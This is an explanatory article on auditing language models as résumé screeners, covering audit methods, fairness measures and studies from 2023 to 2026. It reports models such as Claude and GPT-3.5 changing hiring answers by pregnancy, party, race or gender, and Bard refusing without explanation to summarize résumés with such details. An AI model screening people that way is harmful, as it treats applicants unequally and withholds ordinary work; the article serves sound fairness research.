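# Testing large language models as résumé screeners: audits of race, gender and other identity signals

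## How a résumé audit works and how its gaps are measured

A résumé audit, which economists call a correspondence experiment, submits the same résumé under different identities and compares the decisions. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reports that social scientists and government agencies have used the method for at least fifty years to study employers, landlords and others who decide about people on paper. Researchers have also used it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, since 2023, the year of an early and much-cited test by Veldanda and colleagues.

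*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of more than 100 candidates per job posting, and a language model can read all their résumés in minutes. If the model's answer changes when only the applicant's name changes, it treats people differently for something that has no bearing on the job.

An identity signal is anything in an application that states or suggests that the applicant belongs to a group, such as a name, a pronoun, a club or a statement of pregnancy. Most audits use names, largely because of one experiment on human employers.

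### Two experiments on employers

Before that experiment, researchers often tested for discrimination by sending pairs of trained actors, one Black and one White, to interview for the same jobs. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, identified two problems with this method that fictitious résumés avoid. The actors in a pair still differed despite their training, and they knew the purpose of the study, so they could produce the result they expected without meaning to.

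The two economists took real résumés from job-search websites and swapped the cities, giving Boston job seekers' résumés Chicago schools and employers, and vice versa. They sorted the altered résumés into a better and a weaker pile. From July 2001 to May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in the two cities for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs, usually sending two résumés from each pile. They randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. Then they waited for employers to call or write back about an interview.

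Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers 4,870 résumés, half with White-sounding names and half with Black-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates is 1.5, which is the source of the figure "50 percent more callbacks". Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a White-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of work experience. A higher-quality résumé raised the rate by 2.3 points under a White-sounding name and by 0.5 points under a Black-sounding one, and the smaller increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

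The whole gap comes from 157 of the 1,323 advertisements. In the other 88%, the employer treated the two groups alike, nearly always by calling nobody. Applicants with White-sounding names did better in 8.4% of all advertisements, and those with Black-sounding names did better in 3.5%.

In a much larger successor, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They applied for up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job normally received four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The main estimate of the racial gap is 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the Black contact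 rate.

The average gap over all applicants in the Kline study is 2.1 points, and this is the figure to compare with a language model's gap. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which copies the study's design for language models, gives the gap as 1.6 points. One of the Kline regressions does include a gap of 1.6, but it applies to a baseline applicant (male, under 40, no club or pronouns listed, no associate degree).

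Kline and colleagues also measured how much the gaps varied between companies. The racial gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, and the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black-named applicants lost. The average gender gap was almost zero, but its standard deviation was 2.7 points because some companies favored men and others favored women. An audit that pools many occupations can likewise miss a language model's preferences if they run in opposite directions and cancel out in the average.

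### What a name signals besides race

Every application includes a name, so changing it doesn't make the résumé look unusual. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered signaling race through membership of a minority organization but decided against it because an affiliation may convey more than race. They chose names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other on Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not identify them as Black names, although both were distinctively Black in the birth records.

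Names also convey more than race, and the oldest concern is that they signal social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this by looking up how many mothers of children with each name had finished high school. If employers were reacting to class rather than race, names with better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks within each of the four groups defined by race and sex. The correlation was negative in all four, but none was statistically significant, with only eight or nine names per group.

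That test uses the true background of people with a given name, but an employer acts on a guess about it. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected about 152,000 such guesses from 11,530 Americans on 1,000 full names. Respondents ranked White and Asian names highest on education and income, Black names lower and Hispanic names lowest. They still perceived a class difference between Black and White names when told the person's degree, although the difference shrank a lot when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

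Kline and colleagues compared contact rates name by name and could not detect any difference between first names of the same race and sex. This is some evidence against the idea that employers respond to small differences in the class that names suggest. But nearly all the Black names could still give a similar impression of class, and the survey responses suggest that they do.

Age is a less obvious confound. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, asked 830 people to guess the age of the bearers of 228 first names, including all those in the Boston and Chicago experiment. On average, they guessed younger ages for the Black names than for the White ones. They put Keisha and Aisha at 27, Neil at 43 and Anne at 51, though Leroy, at 49, was an exception. Employers in the experiment could judge age from the work history, so the effect on callbacks may have been small, but an auditor who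 submits a bare profile with no dates does not have that safeguard.

Hispanic and Asian names can also make a person seem foreign. In surveys reported in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023), respondents thought people with Hispanic names were about 20 points less likely to be US citizens than people with White names. They also thought people with Asian surnames were more likely to be citizens if they had English first names.

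A gap in a name audit shows that the name changed the decision. An applicant called Lakisha is no better off if the employer objected to the poverty her name suggested rather than to her race. But explaining why the decision changed, or comparing the sizes of race and age effects, requires names that match on everything except the trait being tested.

### Putting a language model in the employer's place

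In the experiments on employers, no company saw the same résumé under two names, because that would have revealed the experiment. Kline and colleagues even left a day or two between pairs of different applications to avoid detection. The comparison therefore holds only on average, over many employers and résumés. With a language model that starts each request afresh, the auditor can submit the same résumé as Emily's and again as Lakisha's, changing only the name, and repeat this thousands of times.

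Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, covering four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Gao and colleagues created 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants and ran them through fourteen models, producing more than 670,000 answers on race alone. By comparison, Bertrand and Mullainathan took most of a year to test 4,870 résumés.

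An auditor can also check whether a model infers the identity that a résumé is meant to signal. When Gaebler and colleagues prompted their models to state the race and gender of the invented applicants, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time in most cases. This check does not cover the class or age that a model associates with a name. The surveys above measured people's associations, which a model may not share.

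Something is lost in the exchange, however. An employer already has a question, namely which few of these many people to interview, and has a limited number of hours for interviewing them. A model has no question until the auditor writes one, and no shortage of interview slots unless the auditor creates it. Auditors have used three kinds of question:

- **Yes or no.** The model reads one résumé and answers whether the applicant suits the job or should go on to the next stage.
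- **A score.** The model reads one résumé and returns a number, such as a rating from 1 to 5 or a starting salary.
- **A choice or ranking.** The model reads several résumés together and picks one, or puts them in order.

A model can say yes to every candidate or give every candidate a 4, but it cannot put every candidate first. This makes results from the three kinds of question hard to compare, even when the résumés and names are the same.

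Changing the names on résumés cannot reveal every kind of bias. These experiments detect what Fabris and colleagues class as direct discrimination, where the group itself causes the different outcome. Gaebler and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which software deletes names and pronouns before the model reads the résumé. A name audit would then correctly find no gap, but the model might still mark applicants down for any of the many other details associated with a group. For example, Fabris and colleagues note that the languages listed on a résumé can correlate strongly with a migration background.

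### Turning answers into gaps

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor gives a model 100 résumés, all suited to a teaching job, and asks whether to advance each candidate. The auditor submits each résumé twice, once under the name Emily and once under the name Lakisha. The model's answer is yes for 94 of the Emily versions and 90 of the Lakisha versions.

The *yes rate* is the share of résumés to which the model answers yes, here 94% for one group and 90% for the other. The *callback gap* is the difference between these rates, 4 percentage points. Since every résumé in this set is suitable, the yes rate is also the *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of résumés belonging to the job category that get a yes. The *equal opportunity gap* is the difference in TPR between two groups, again 4 points. The *adverse impact ratio* divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group,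 here 90 / 94 = 0.96. This is well above 0.8, the usual warning threshold in US practice (the "four-fifths rule").

Is a gap of 4 points in 100 résumés more than noise? That depends on the *discordant pairs*, meaning the résumés that get a different answer under each name. Pairs with matching answers add nothing to the gap, just as the employers who called nobody added nothing in Boston and Chicago. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only Emily gets a yes and *c* the number in which only Lakisha does. The gap fixes *b* − *c* at 4, but *b* and *c* could be 4 and 0, or 10 and 6. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues use, computes

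(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

and counts the gap as significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds about 3.84. The two cases give 2.25 and 0.56, so neither passes. With 1,000 résumés and the same proportions, the results are 38 and 9.5, and both do. This is why the cheapness of asking a model matters so much: a few points of bias are invisible in a hundred résumés and plain in a few thousand.

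Suppose the auditor adds 100 résumés that do not suit the job, such as those of accountants and chefs. The model should answer no for these, and the *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share for which it does. Suppose also that the model now treats the suitable résumés alike.

| | Emily | Lakisha |
|---|---|---|
| Yes answers, 100 suitable résumés | 94 | 94 |
| Yes answers, 100 unsuitable résumés | 20 | 10 |
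| TPR | 94% | 94% |
| TNR | 80% | 90% |
| Yes rate over all 200 | 57% | 52% |

The equal opportunity gap is zero. The *demographic parity gap*, which is the difference in yes rate over all résumés, suitable or not, is 5 points. The model answers yes to more unsuitable résumés under the name Emily than under Lakisha, which an audit of only qualified applicants would have missed. The demographic parity gap can also be zero when qualified Lakishas are at a disadvantage. If the model answers yes to 94 suitable and 10 unsuitable résumés for Emily, and to 90 and 14 for Lakisha, both names get 104 yes answers out of 200.

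In a real pool of applicants, a demographic parity gap may also arise because one group contains more suitable people. Gaebler and colleagues first computed adverse impact ratios for the Texas applicants as they were, then changed the names to address this problem. In an audit, the same résumés appear under both names, so the quality of the pool cannot explain the gap.

Points and ratios can also rank gaps differently. In the invented audit of suitable résumés, the gap was 4 points and the ratio 0.96. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a smaller gap, 3.2 points, but because callback rates were so low, the ratio was 0.67, well below the warning line. For Kline and colleagues, it was 0.92. The relative gap in the invented audit is larger when measured by rejections. The model passed 94 Emilys and 90 Lakishas, so it turned down 6 Emilys and 10 Lakishas, or two-thirds more Lakishas.

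The measures stop working when a model answers yes (or no) to nearly everyone, because this leaves almost no room for a gap to show. This is called *saturation*. If a model gives 100 yes answers under each name, the gap is zero and the ratio is 1, even if it would favor one name when only ten interviews were available.

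## The 2023 yes-or-no test of GPT-3.5, Bard and Claude

*Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob and colleagues, 2023) repeated Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with chatbots in place of employers. The team tested three products from mid-2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT), Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Siddharth Garg of New York University led the team, which posted the paper in October 2023 and presented a workshop version, *Investigating Hiring Bias in Large Language Models*, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that December.

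The paper is best known for finding no detectable bias by race or gender. Its appendix contains large gaps that the main measure misses, and enough detail to calculate the smallest racial gap the test could have detected.

### One résumé under four names

The team began with 2,484 résumés from the careers website livecareer.com, sorted into 24 job categories and stripped of personal details. In the dataset's description on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, they are called résumé examples, each labelled with the category of job it was used to apply for. A résumé therefore counts as "suitable" in this study if its label matches the job category, regardless of how any employer judged it. The researchers read a sample to check that the labels fitted, according to NYU Tandon's press release *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (2023).

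The team started with three categories because of limits on the chatbots' programming interfaces. These contained 334 résumés: 120 in information technology (IT), 102 in teaching and 112 in construction. The team made four versions of each résumé, 1,336 in all, with a name and matching pronouns for each combination of Black or White and male or female. The names follow the Boston and Chicago experiment, with first names such as Meredith, Brendan, Latonya and Tremayne and surnames such as Murphy and Washington.

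The team also made versions with a *flag*, a sentence that discloses one more fact about the applicant. Some flags reported maternity or paternity leave. Others said the applicant was pregnant (on women's résumés only) or linked the applicant to the Democratic or Republican party. The wording followed common advice on writing résumés.

The party comparison is easier to interpret than the other two because both versions contain a political sentence and only the party differs. The pregnancy and leave comparisons each used one résumé with the added sentence and one without it. Few people announce a pregnancy on a résumé, so a model might react to the odd sentence as well as to the pregnancy. Separating these effects would require a control résumé with an equally odd but harmless sentence, for example about moving house.

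### The question and the scoring

The prompt gave the model a résumé and asked whether it was appropriate for a named job category, allowing only yes or no as an answer. Veldanda and colleagues adjusted the wording to make the answers as accurate as possible, without looking at bias. They also chose the categories, models, flags and measures in advance, to reduce the risk of reporting whichever gaps turned up. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model pick the most likely next word every time instead of drawing at random.

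The team asked about all three categories for each résumé. For IT, this gives 120 suitable résumés and 214 unsuitable ones from the teachers and construction workers. GPT-3.5 and Bard answered correctly 94% of the time, and Claude 68%. Claude did barely better than a program that always answered no, which would score 67% because no is the right answer in two cases out of three.

The main measure was the equal opportunity gap, the difference in TPR between two groups. The team called a gap large if the lower TPR was less than 85% of the higher one, a slightly stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. They tested for statistical significance with Fisher's exact test, which uses the counts of yes and no answers in two groups to calculate the probability of a gap at least that large if the answers were unrelated to group. They counted a gap as significant if this probability was below 5%.

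### Small gaps for names, large ones for flags

No gap by race or gender was significant in the three categories. The team later ran Bard and Claude on all 24 categories, which produced 96 more gaps by race or gender, none of them significant. Claude's TPR for Black and White names differed by three versions out of 240 in IT and by one out of 224 in construction.

Claude's TPR in IT, however, changed by 28 percentage points with the pregnancy flag and differed by 47 points between Democrats and Republicans. The pregnancy gap was significant in all 24 categories, ranging from 23 points in human resources to 67 in automobile jobs. The party gap was significant in 23 categories. The maternity leave gap was significant in 19 but was usually much smaller, at 6 points in IT and 15 in construction.

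The 24-category table gives the sizes of the gaps but not their direction. In the NYU Tandon release, Garg describes leave as hurting applicants, saying that these employment gaps "can wrongly weed out otherwise qualified candidates". The headline's "mom penalty" is a little misleading, since the release also reports pronounced effects for paternity leave. Garg's reason for singling out mothers is that they take such leave more often.

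Bard did best. The flags affected its answers much less than Claude's, but they did have an effect. Bard's leave gap was significant in 8 of the 24 categories, its party gap in 4 and its pregnancy gap in 1. That is 13 significant results out of 72, where chance alone would produce three or four. Two of the gaps reached 16 points. These results don't quite support the release's claim that Bard showed a "remarkably consistent lack of bias" on every attribute tested.

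The team also tested newer or smaller models on the original three categories. Claude-2, Anthropic's next version, still had pregnancy gaps of 11 to 26 points, but its party gaps were only 6 to 8 points. The 47-point party gap therefore appeared in only one version of Claude, and later audits of parenthood and politics have had to test other models afresh. For Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, no gap exceeded 2 points. The table lists only TPR gaps for this model, so saturation could also explain the result.

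### What the true positive rate leaves out

An equal opportunity gap compares yes rates only among suitable résumés, while a demographic parity gap compares them across all résumés. The pregnancy flag barely changed GPT-3.5's yes rate for suitable résumés (the true positive rate), but the demographic parity gaps were 29 points in IT, 32 in teaching and 23 in construction. Nearly all of the change in the overall yes rate must therefore have come from unsuitable résumés.

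If 94% of GPT-3.5's answers were right, it said yes to at most about 9% of unsuitable résumés without the flag. That rate could not have fallen by 30 or 40 points, so it must have risen. GPT-3.5 was more willing to call a teacher suitable for construction, or a construction worker suitable for IT, if the résumé said she was pregnant.

This bias does not directly hurt a qualified pregnant woman, but an employer who noticed it would have reason to discount her yes. The cause is unclear. Training against discrimination may have made yes the safer answer to any résumé that mentioned pregnancy, but the experiment cannot test this guess.

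In teaching, GPT-3.5 judged one party's résumés much less accurately than the other's, but the overall yes rate hides most of this difference. The demographic parity gap is only 11 points, while the sum of the TPR gap and the TNR gap, which the appendix calls "equalized odds", is 59. With 102 suitable résumés and 232 unsuitable ones, this can happen only if one party's members got a yes less often than the other's when they were suitable and more often when they were not.

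GPT-3.5's figures are slightly inconsistent. For race in teaching, the demographic parity gap is larger than the sum of the TPR and TNR gaps, which is impossible if the model answered every question for both groups. The discrepancies are a point or two, too small to affect the results for pregnancy and political party.

### Adding a statement and moving the sentence

Veldanda and colleagues separately tested two changes on Bard and Claude. They added an equal-opportunity-employer statement to the prompt, an early form of what later studies call an anti-bias instruction, and they moved the leave and pregnancy sentences to a different place in the résumé. Bard's gaps were small with and without each change. The table gives Claude's gaps in percentage points for IT, teaching and construction, in that order.

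| Claude's gap | Original | Statement added | Sentence moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maternity leave, TPR | 6, 6, 15 | 3, 2, 14 | 6, 3, 8 |
| Maternity leave, yes rate | 18, 24, 20 | 9, 26, 32 | 10, 11, 12 |
| Pregnancy, TPR | 28, 30, 45 | 2, 5, 4 | 11, 17, 28 |
| Pregnancy, yes rate | 31, 39, 33 | 3, 13, 14 | 11, 14, 19 |
| Party, TPR | 47, 39, 34 | 48, 40, 34 | not tested |
| Party, yes rate | 22, 16, 14 | 42, 20, 16 | not tested |

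The statement nearly eliminated the pregnancy gap in TPR but did not reduce the gap for political party. One possible explanation is that American equal-opportunity statements usually list sex and often pregnancy, but seldom politics, so the model may have applied the statement only to traits it associates with such language. If so, such an instruction covers only some traits, and an auditor would have to test each trait separately.

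The yes rates are less encouraging. With the statement in the prompt, the pregnancy flag still changed Claude's yes rate by 13 or 14 points in teaching and construction, because the answers to unsuitable résumés still depended on the flag. The leave gap in construction grew from 20 points to 32. The party gap in IT grew from 22 points to 42, although the TPR gap hardly changed. An employer who checked only qualified applicants would have missed both increases.

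Veldanda and colleagues found no significant race or gender gap to begin with, so their study could not have shown that prompting reduces one. Some later papers credit it with that finding anyway. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) cites it as evidence that prompting was enough to mitigate race and gender bias.

Moving the sentence, without changing the information in the résumé, cut Claude's pregnancy gaps in TPR by between a third and three-fifths and roughly halved the leave gaps in yes rate. If Claude had been applying a fixed preference against pregnant applicants, the sentence's position should have made little difference. This suggests that part of the gap came from how prominent or out of place the sentence was. Part of it did not, however, since the pregnancy gap remained significant in every category.

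### Summarizing first, then deciding

Recruiters also use language models to shorten résumés, so the team asked each chatbot for a brief summary that kept the information most important for employment, then counted how often the summaries mentioned each flag. Some cells in the results table look miscopied (Claude's figures for leave in construction almost repeat Bard's), so only the broad pattern is safe to use. Claude mentioned the pregnancy in at least 80% of summaries in every category. GPT-3.5 usually left out pregnancy and political party but often kept the employment gap.

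Bard often refused, without explanation, to summarize a résumé that contained a flag. Veldanda and colleagues suggest that its makers had restricted it so heavily that it was sometimes unusable. If a screening tool returns nothing for women who mention a pregnancy, an employer might not consider them, so a refusal could matter as much as a no. The yes-or-no tables do not measure this unequal treatment.

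The team then put the summaries through the original yes-or-no test, and the gaps shrank for all three chatbots, even Claude. To check whether this was because the summaries had dropped the flags, the researchers looked only at summaries that still contained one, and found little evidence of bias there either. This is weak evidence for GPT-3.5 on political party, because no more than 13% of summaries in any group kept the flag and the sample was tiny. Claude's pregnancy results are more informative, because most of its summaries mentioned the pregnancy and the gap still shrank.

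The NYU Tandon release suggests that a summary helps a model pick out relevant information. That is plausible for Claude, which did poorly with full résumés. But the next experiment showed that the finding does not extend to every model.

### Looking for reasons in Alpaca

The makers of GPT-3.5, Bard and Claude did not let outsiders see the models' internal probabilities, so the team turned to Alpaca, a smaller open model, for a closer look. Alpaca could not process a full résumé, so the team had GPT-3.5 summarize the résumés and then added the flags to the summaries. Even with summaries, Alpaca's TPR changed significantly with leave, pregnancy and political party.

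The team then used a method from Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2023), in *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding*. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word (more precisely, every next token, which may be part of a word) and choosing one. Contrastive input decoding runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail and favors words that are likelier after the first prompt than after the second. If *p*(*w*) is the probability of word *w* after the first prompt and *p*′(*w*) its probability after the second, the method replaces *p*(*w*) with a quantity proportional to

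*p*(*w*) × exp(λ[*p*(*w*) − *p*′(*w*)])

λ sets the strength of the contrast, and λ = 0 gives ordinary writing. The method adds each chosen word to both prompts before the next step, so the prompts still differ only in the original detail.

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The résumé is not suitable because of her". It gives "experience" a probability of 0.30 if the résumé has a pregnancy flag and 0.31 if it does not. It gives "pregnancy" 0.04 with the flag and 0.001 without. If the model always picked the more likely word, it would choose "experience" in both cases. With λ at 50, the weight of "experience" falls to about 0.18 and that of "pregnancy" rises to about 0.28, so the model chooses "pregnancy" instead.

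Yona and colleagues tested contrastive decoding on sentences about a software developer who had failed an interview. When the developer had a common Egyptian male name, T5 ordinarily gave harmless reasons for the failure, such as being too short. With contrastive decoding, its reasons included an unresolved legal issue and an accent that made the man seem like an immigrant. GPT-2, an older model, gave being a Muslim as a reason even without contrastive decoding.

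Veldanda and colleagues gave Alpaca two prompts, one with a flag in the résumé and one without, that both ended with "The resume is not suitable because". Some completions for pregnancy read "She is pregnant" or "Because of her pregnancy". One completion for political affiliation described membership of the Republican party as a possible conflict of interest for some employers. Another, for maternity leave, called the mention of leave irrelevant to the job and a possible liability. This last completion objects to including the information, and a control sentence would have shown whether the objection was to irrelevant information in general or to the leave itself.

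These completions are suggestive but do not explain Alpaca's decisions. The prompt assumes a rejection, so the model has to give a reason even for a résumé it would have accepted. The method then amplifies whatever the flag made more likely, however unlikely it was to begin with. The researchers also report that such reasons appeared only some of the time. The experiment shows that Alpaca could link the flags to unsuitability. It is unknown how much of the measured gap came from that link, or whether Claude's much larger gaps had a similar source.

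### How small a gap the test could detect

The study tested every scraped résumé with names from all four groups, so the Black and White applicants had exactly the same qualifications, and so did the men and women. Gao and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that differences in education, experience and skills among the résumés make it difficult to isolate the effect of race. The variety even helps a little, because the result does not depend on one invented applicant.

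The study's weakness is its use of Fisher's exact test, which treats the 240 Black-named IT versions and the 240 White-named ones as unrelated groups, although both sets come from the same 120 résumés. Fisher's test does not account for pairing, and McNemar's test is the right choice for paired yes-or-no data, according to *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons.

The cost is easy to estimate. With 240 versions per group and a TPR near 95%, the standard error of the gap in an unpaired comparison is

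√(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 240) ≈ 0.02

or 2 percentage points. Suppose the model says no to 12 of the 240 White-named versions. Fisher's test will not report a significant difference until it says no to 25 of the Black-named ones, a gap of 5.4 points. McNemar's test can reach significance with six discordant pairs, if all six go against the same group, which is a gap of 2.5 points.

So in any one category the test would usually have missed gaps below 5 or 6 points. The racial gap among employers was 3.2 points in Boston and Chicago, and 2.1 points in the study by Kline and colleagues. To detect a 2.1-point gap 80% of the time, an unpaired test at this TPR would need about 1,700 versions per group, seven times as many as the 2023 test had in IT.

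The 24-category results show a sign of this insensitivity. Even if names made no difference, a test with a 5% false-positive rate should have flagged about five of the 96 race and gender gaps by chance, but it flagged none. Fisher's test is conservative when nearly everyone gets the same answer, even with unpaired data, and ignoring the pairing makes it more conservative.

At least one of the nonsignificant gaps was probably real. When the question was about construction, Claude's yes rates for men and women differed by 5.1 points over all résumés, or 34 of 668 versions. This difference would be significant under McNemar's test unless more than 280 of the 668 pairs got different answers, which would be a lot for a change of name and pronouns. But it is only one of 18 such comparisons across the three chatbots, and the gap fell to 1.7 points when the prompt included the equal-opportunity statement,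 so it may have been limited to one wording. Claude-2's race gaps in TPR were 3 to 4 points in all three categories, as large as the gap in Boston and Chicago, and were also reported as no evidence of bias.

For Bard and the first Claude, however, the 24-category run is stronger evidence of no difference than the significance tests are. Regardless of which group they favored, the race gaps averaged 0.7 points for Bard and 1.7 for Claude, and the gender gaps averaged 1.6 and 1.3. Any overall preference by race or gender among suitable résumés was therefore small for both models, and probably smaller than these averages, because some of the gaps presumably ran in opposite directions.

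GPT-3.5 was not part of that run, so its null result comes from only three categories. Its yes rates for Black and White names differed by 1.0 points in IT, 2.1 in teaching and 1.6 in construction. None of these differences was significant, but they are close in size to the 2.1-point gap in favor of White names that Gao and colleagues later found for GPT-3.5 with 24,024 pairs. The match could be a coincidence, because the appendix does not give the direction of the earlier gaps and Gao and colleagues asked a different question. The two results do not conflict, since the 2023 test could not have distinguished a gap of that size from zero.

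The question also made a gap by name less likely. Veldanda and colleagues asked whether a résumé fitted a broad field of work, and the résumés that didn't fit came from quite different fields. A teacher's résumé differs from a construction worker's in almost every line, so few cases are close enough for a name to change the answer. An employer who has to pick ten of a hundred teachers for interview faces many more close decisions. Claude's party gap is more remarkable because it appeared on the easier question. In at least 47% of cases, changing the party changed Claude's answer on whether an IT résumé belonged in IT.

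## Other yes-or-no audits, from 2023 to the newest models

Two months after Veldanda and colleagues posted their study, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) published *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, a yes-or-no test that did find differences by race and gender. They asked the company's own Claude 2.0 to make hypothetical decisions about people, and its answers favored women and people who were not white. Later yes-or-no audits have mostly found average gaps of a few points, but the groups that gain vary between audits, sometimes even for the same model.

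### Reading the probability instead of the word

Tamkin and colleagues had a language model draft decision questions and kept 70 of them, from granting parole to approving a mortgage. Only two concern a job offer. Each question describes a person in a paragraph, and a yes always benefits that person. The team filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, for a total of 9,450 questions. In a second version, a name such as Jalen Washington replaced the stated race and gender, but the age stayed as a number.

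The team recorded the probability that the model gave to "yes" as its next word, *p*, rescaled so that yes and no add up to 1, and converted it to log odds:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

A regression then estimated how far each trait shifts the log odds from those of a 60-year-old white man. Tamkin and colleagues call this shift the discrimination score. A positive score favors the group, and zero means no difference.

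Log odds avoid the problem of saturation. A score of +1 can mean that *p* rises from 50% to 73%, or only from 95% to 98%. In the second case, a model that always prints the likelier word answers yes both times, so an audit of its printed answers would find no difference. A score above zero therefore doesn't show that any decision changed.

When the question stated race and gender, Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and every non-white group over white men. It disfavored people over 60. When names signaled race and gender instead, the racial differences were much smaller, and the difference for Black names was no longer significant. Rewriting the questions changed the size of the effects but not their direction. Emotional wording enlarged them, and a formal bulleted list shrank them.

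The team also tried adding anti-bias instructions. Two of the most effective were telling the model that discrimination was illegal and asking it to imagine a profile with the protected traits removed. Each cut the average score over seven traits to about 0.15, while the new answers kept a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones. The correlation matters because a model could also eliminate the gap by giving everyone the same answer, which would make it useless. A score of 0.15 still adds nearly 4 percentage points when *p* is 50%, more than most of the racial gaps in later audits.

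An instruction can also increase bias. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models from 2023 and 2024 a real résumé, mentioned that places were limited, and asked whether to hire the candidate. Across the models, women were 14.46% more likely than men with the same résumé to get a yes. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference when the team put pronouns after gender-neutral names (*p*-value 0.26). When they told it to "uphold our company values of diversity, equity, and inclusion" by judging everyone fairly, the *p*-value fell to practically zero. The wording may explain why the result differs from Claude 2.0's, since Tamkin's more effective instructions told the model to disregard the traits, while this one brought up values that a model could treat as a reason to prefer some groups.

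### Acceptance emails

An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to write an email telling an applicant the outcome of their application. The prompt didn't specify the outcome, so the model had to choose one. It gave a first name, usually a job title, and sometimes a phrase such as "somewhat qualified", but no résumé. Using 300 names and 820 versions of the prompt, the team collected over 2 million emails. They removed the names, then used a simple classifier to sort the emails into acceptances and rejections.

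The names covered six groups: White, Black and Hispanic women and men. In the seven job settings that all five models received, the gap in acceptance rates between the most and least accepted groups ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 points across models. Three of the five models accepted Hispanic men least often, while Mistral-7b accepted White women least often and Llama-2-70b accepted Hispanic women least often. An and colleagues therefore overstate their main results when they describe Hispanic men as uniformly the least accepted group.

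Averaging over all the prompts also obscures a larger gap in Mistral's results. The model accepted nearly 99% of "highly qualified" applicants and 0.3% of unqualified ones, so groups could not differ much at those levels. Among the "somewhat qualified", it accepted 52.8% of White men and 42.9% of White women, a 10-point gap that shrinks to 2.3 points in the average.

GPT-3.5 accepted women more often than men in all three ethnic groups, by an average of 2.3 points. It accepted White names 0.4 points more often than Black ones, a difference that chance could easily explain given the 19,200 emails it wrote.

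### Decisions that flip

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a set of fairness tests covering nine uses of language models, included a hiring task in which the model answered ADMIT or REJECT. The task used 500 pairs of real job postings and anonymized résumés from a technology job site, matched by skill, level of English and experience. Each résumé had one neutral version and six that opened by stating an identity, such as "Arab female software engineer". The six combined two genders with the labels Western, Arab and Asian.

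The results are flip rates, the share of decisions that changed when the identity did. Claude 4 had the lowest, at 9.1%, followed by o4-mini (9.4%), GPT-4.1 (10.7%) and GPT-4.1-mini (11.2%). DeepSeek-V3 changed 17.5% of its decisions. Meta's three small Llama models changed between 19.3% and 37.0%, and the smallest changed the most.

A flip rate shows how often decisions change, but not who gains. If 10% of decisions flip, the changes could all go against Arab women, or half could favor them and half go against them. Some flips may also have nothing to do with identity. Few people begin a résumé this way, so the unusual opening may itself change the decision, and some models give different answers to the same request. Sending the neutral résumé twice would have shown how many flips to expect from chance alone.

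### Fourteen models, 24,024 pairs each

Gao, Jiang and Yan ran the largest of these audits in 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White. The researchers told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer, with only yes or no, whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. They set the temperature to 0. For the gender test, they compared 48,048 pairs, each made up of a man and a woman with names from the same racial group.

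In the table, positive gaps favor White names or men, and negative gaps favor Black names or women. Gaps in parentheses are not statistically significant. The yes rates come from the race test.

| Model | Year | Yes rate | Race gap (points) | Only White name gets yes | Only Black name gets yes | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
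| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | (−0.35) | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | (−0.16) | 428 | 467 | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | 926 | 1,016 | (−0.03) |
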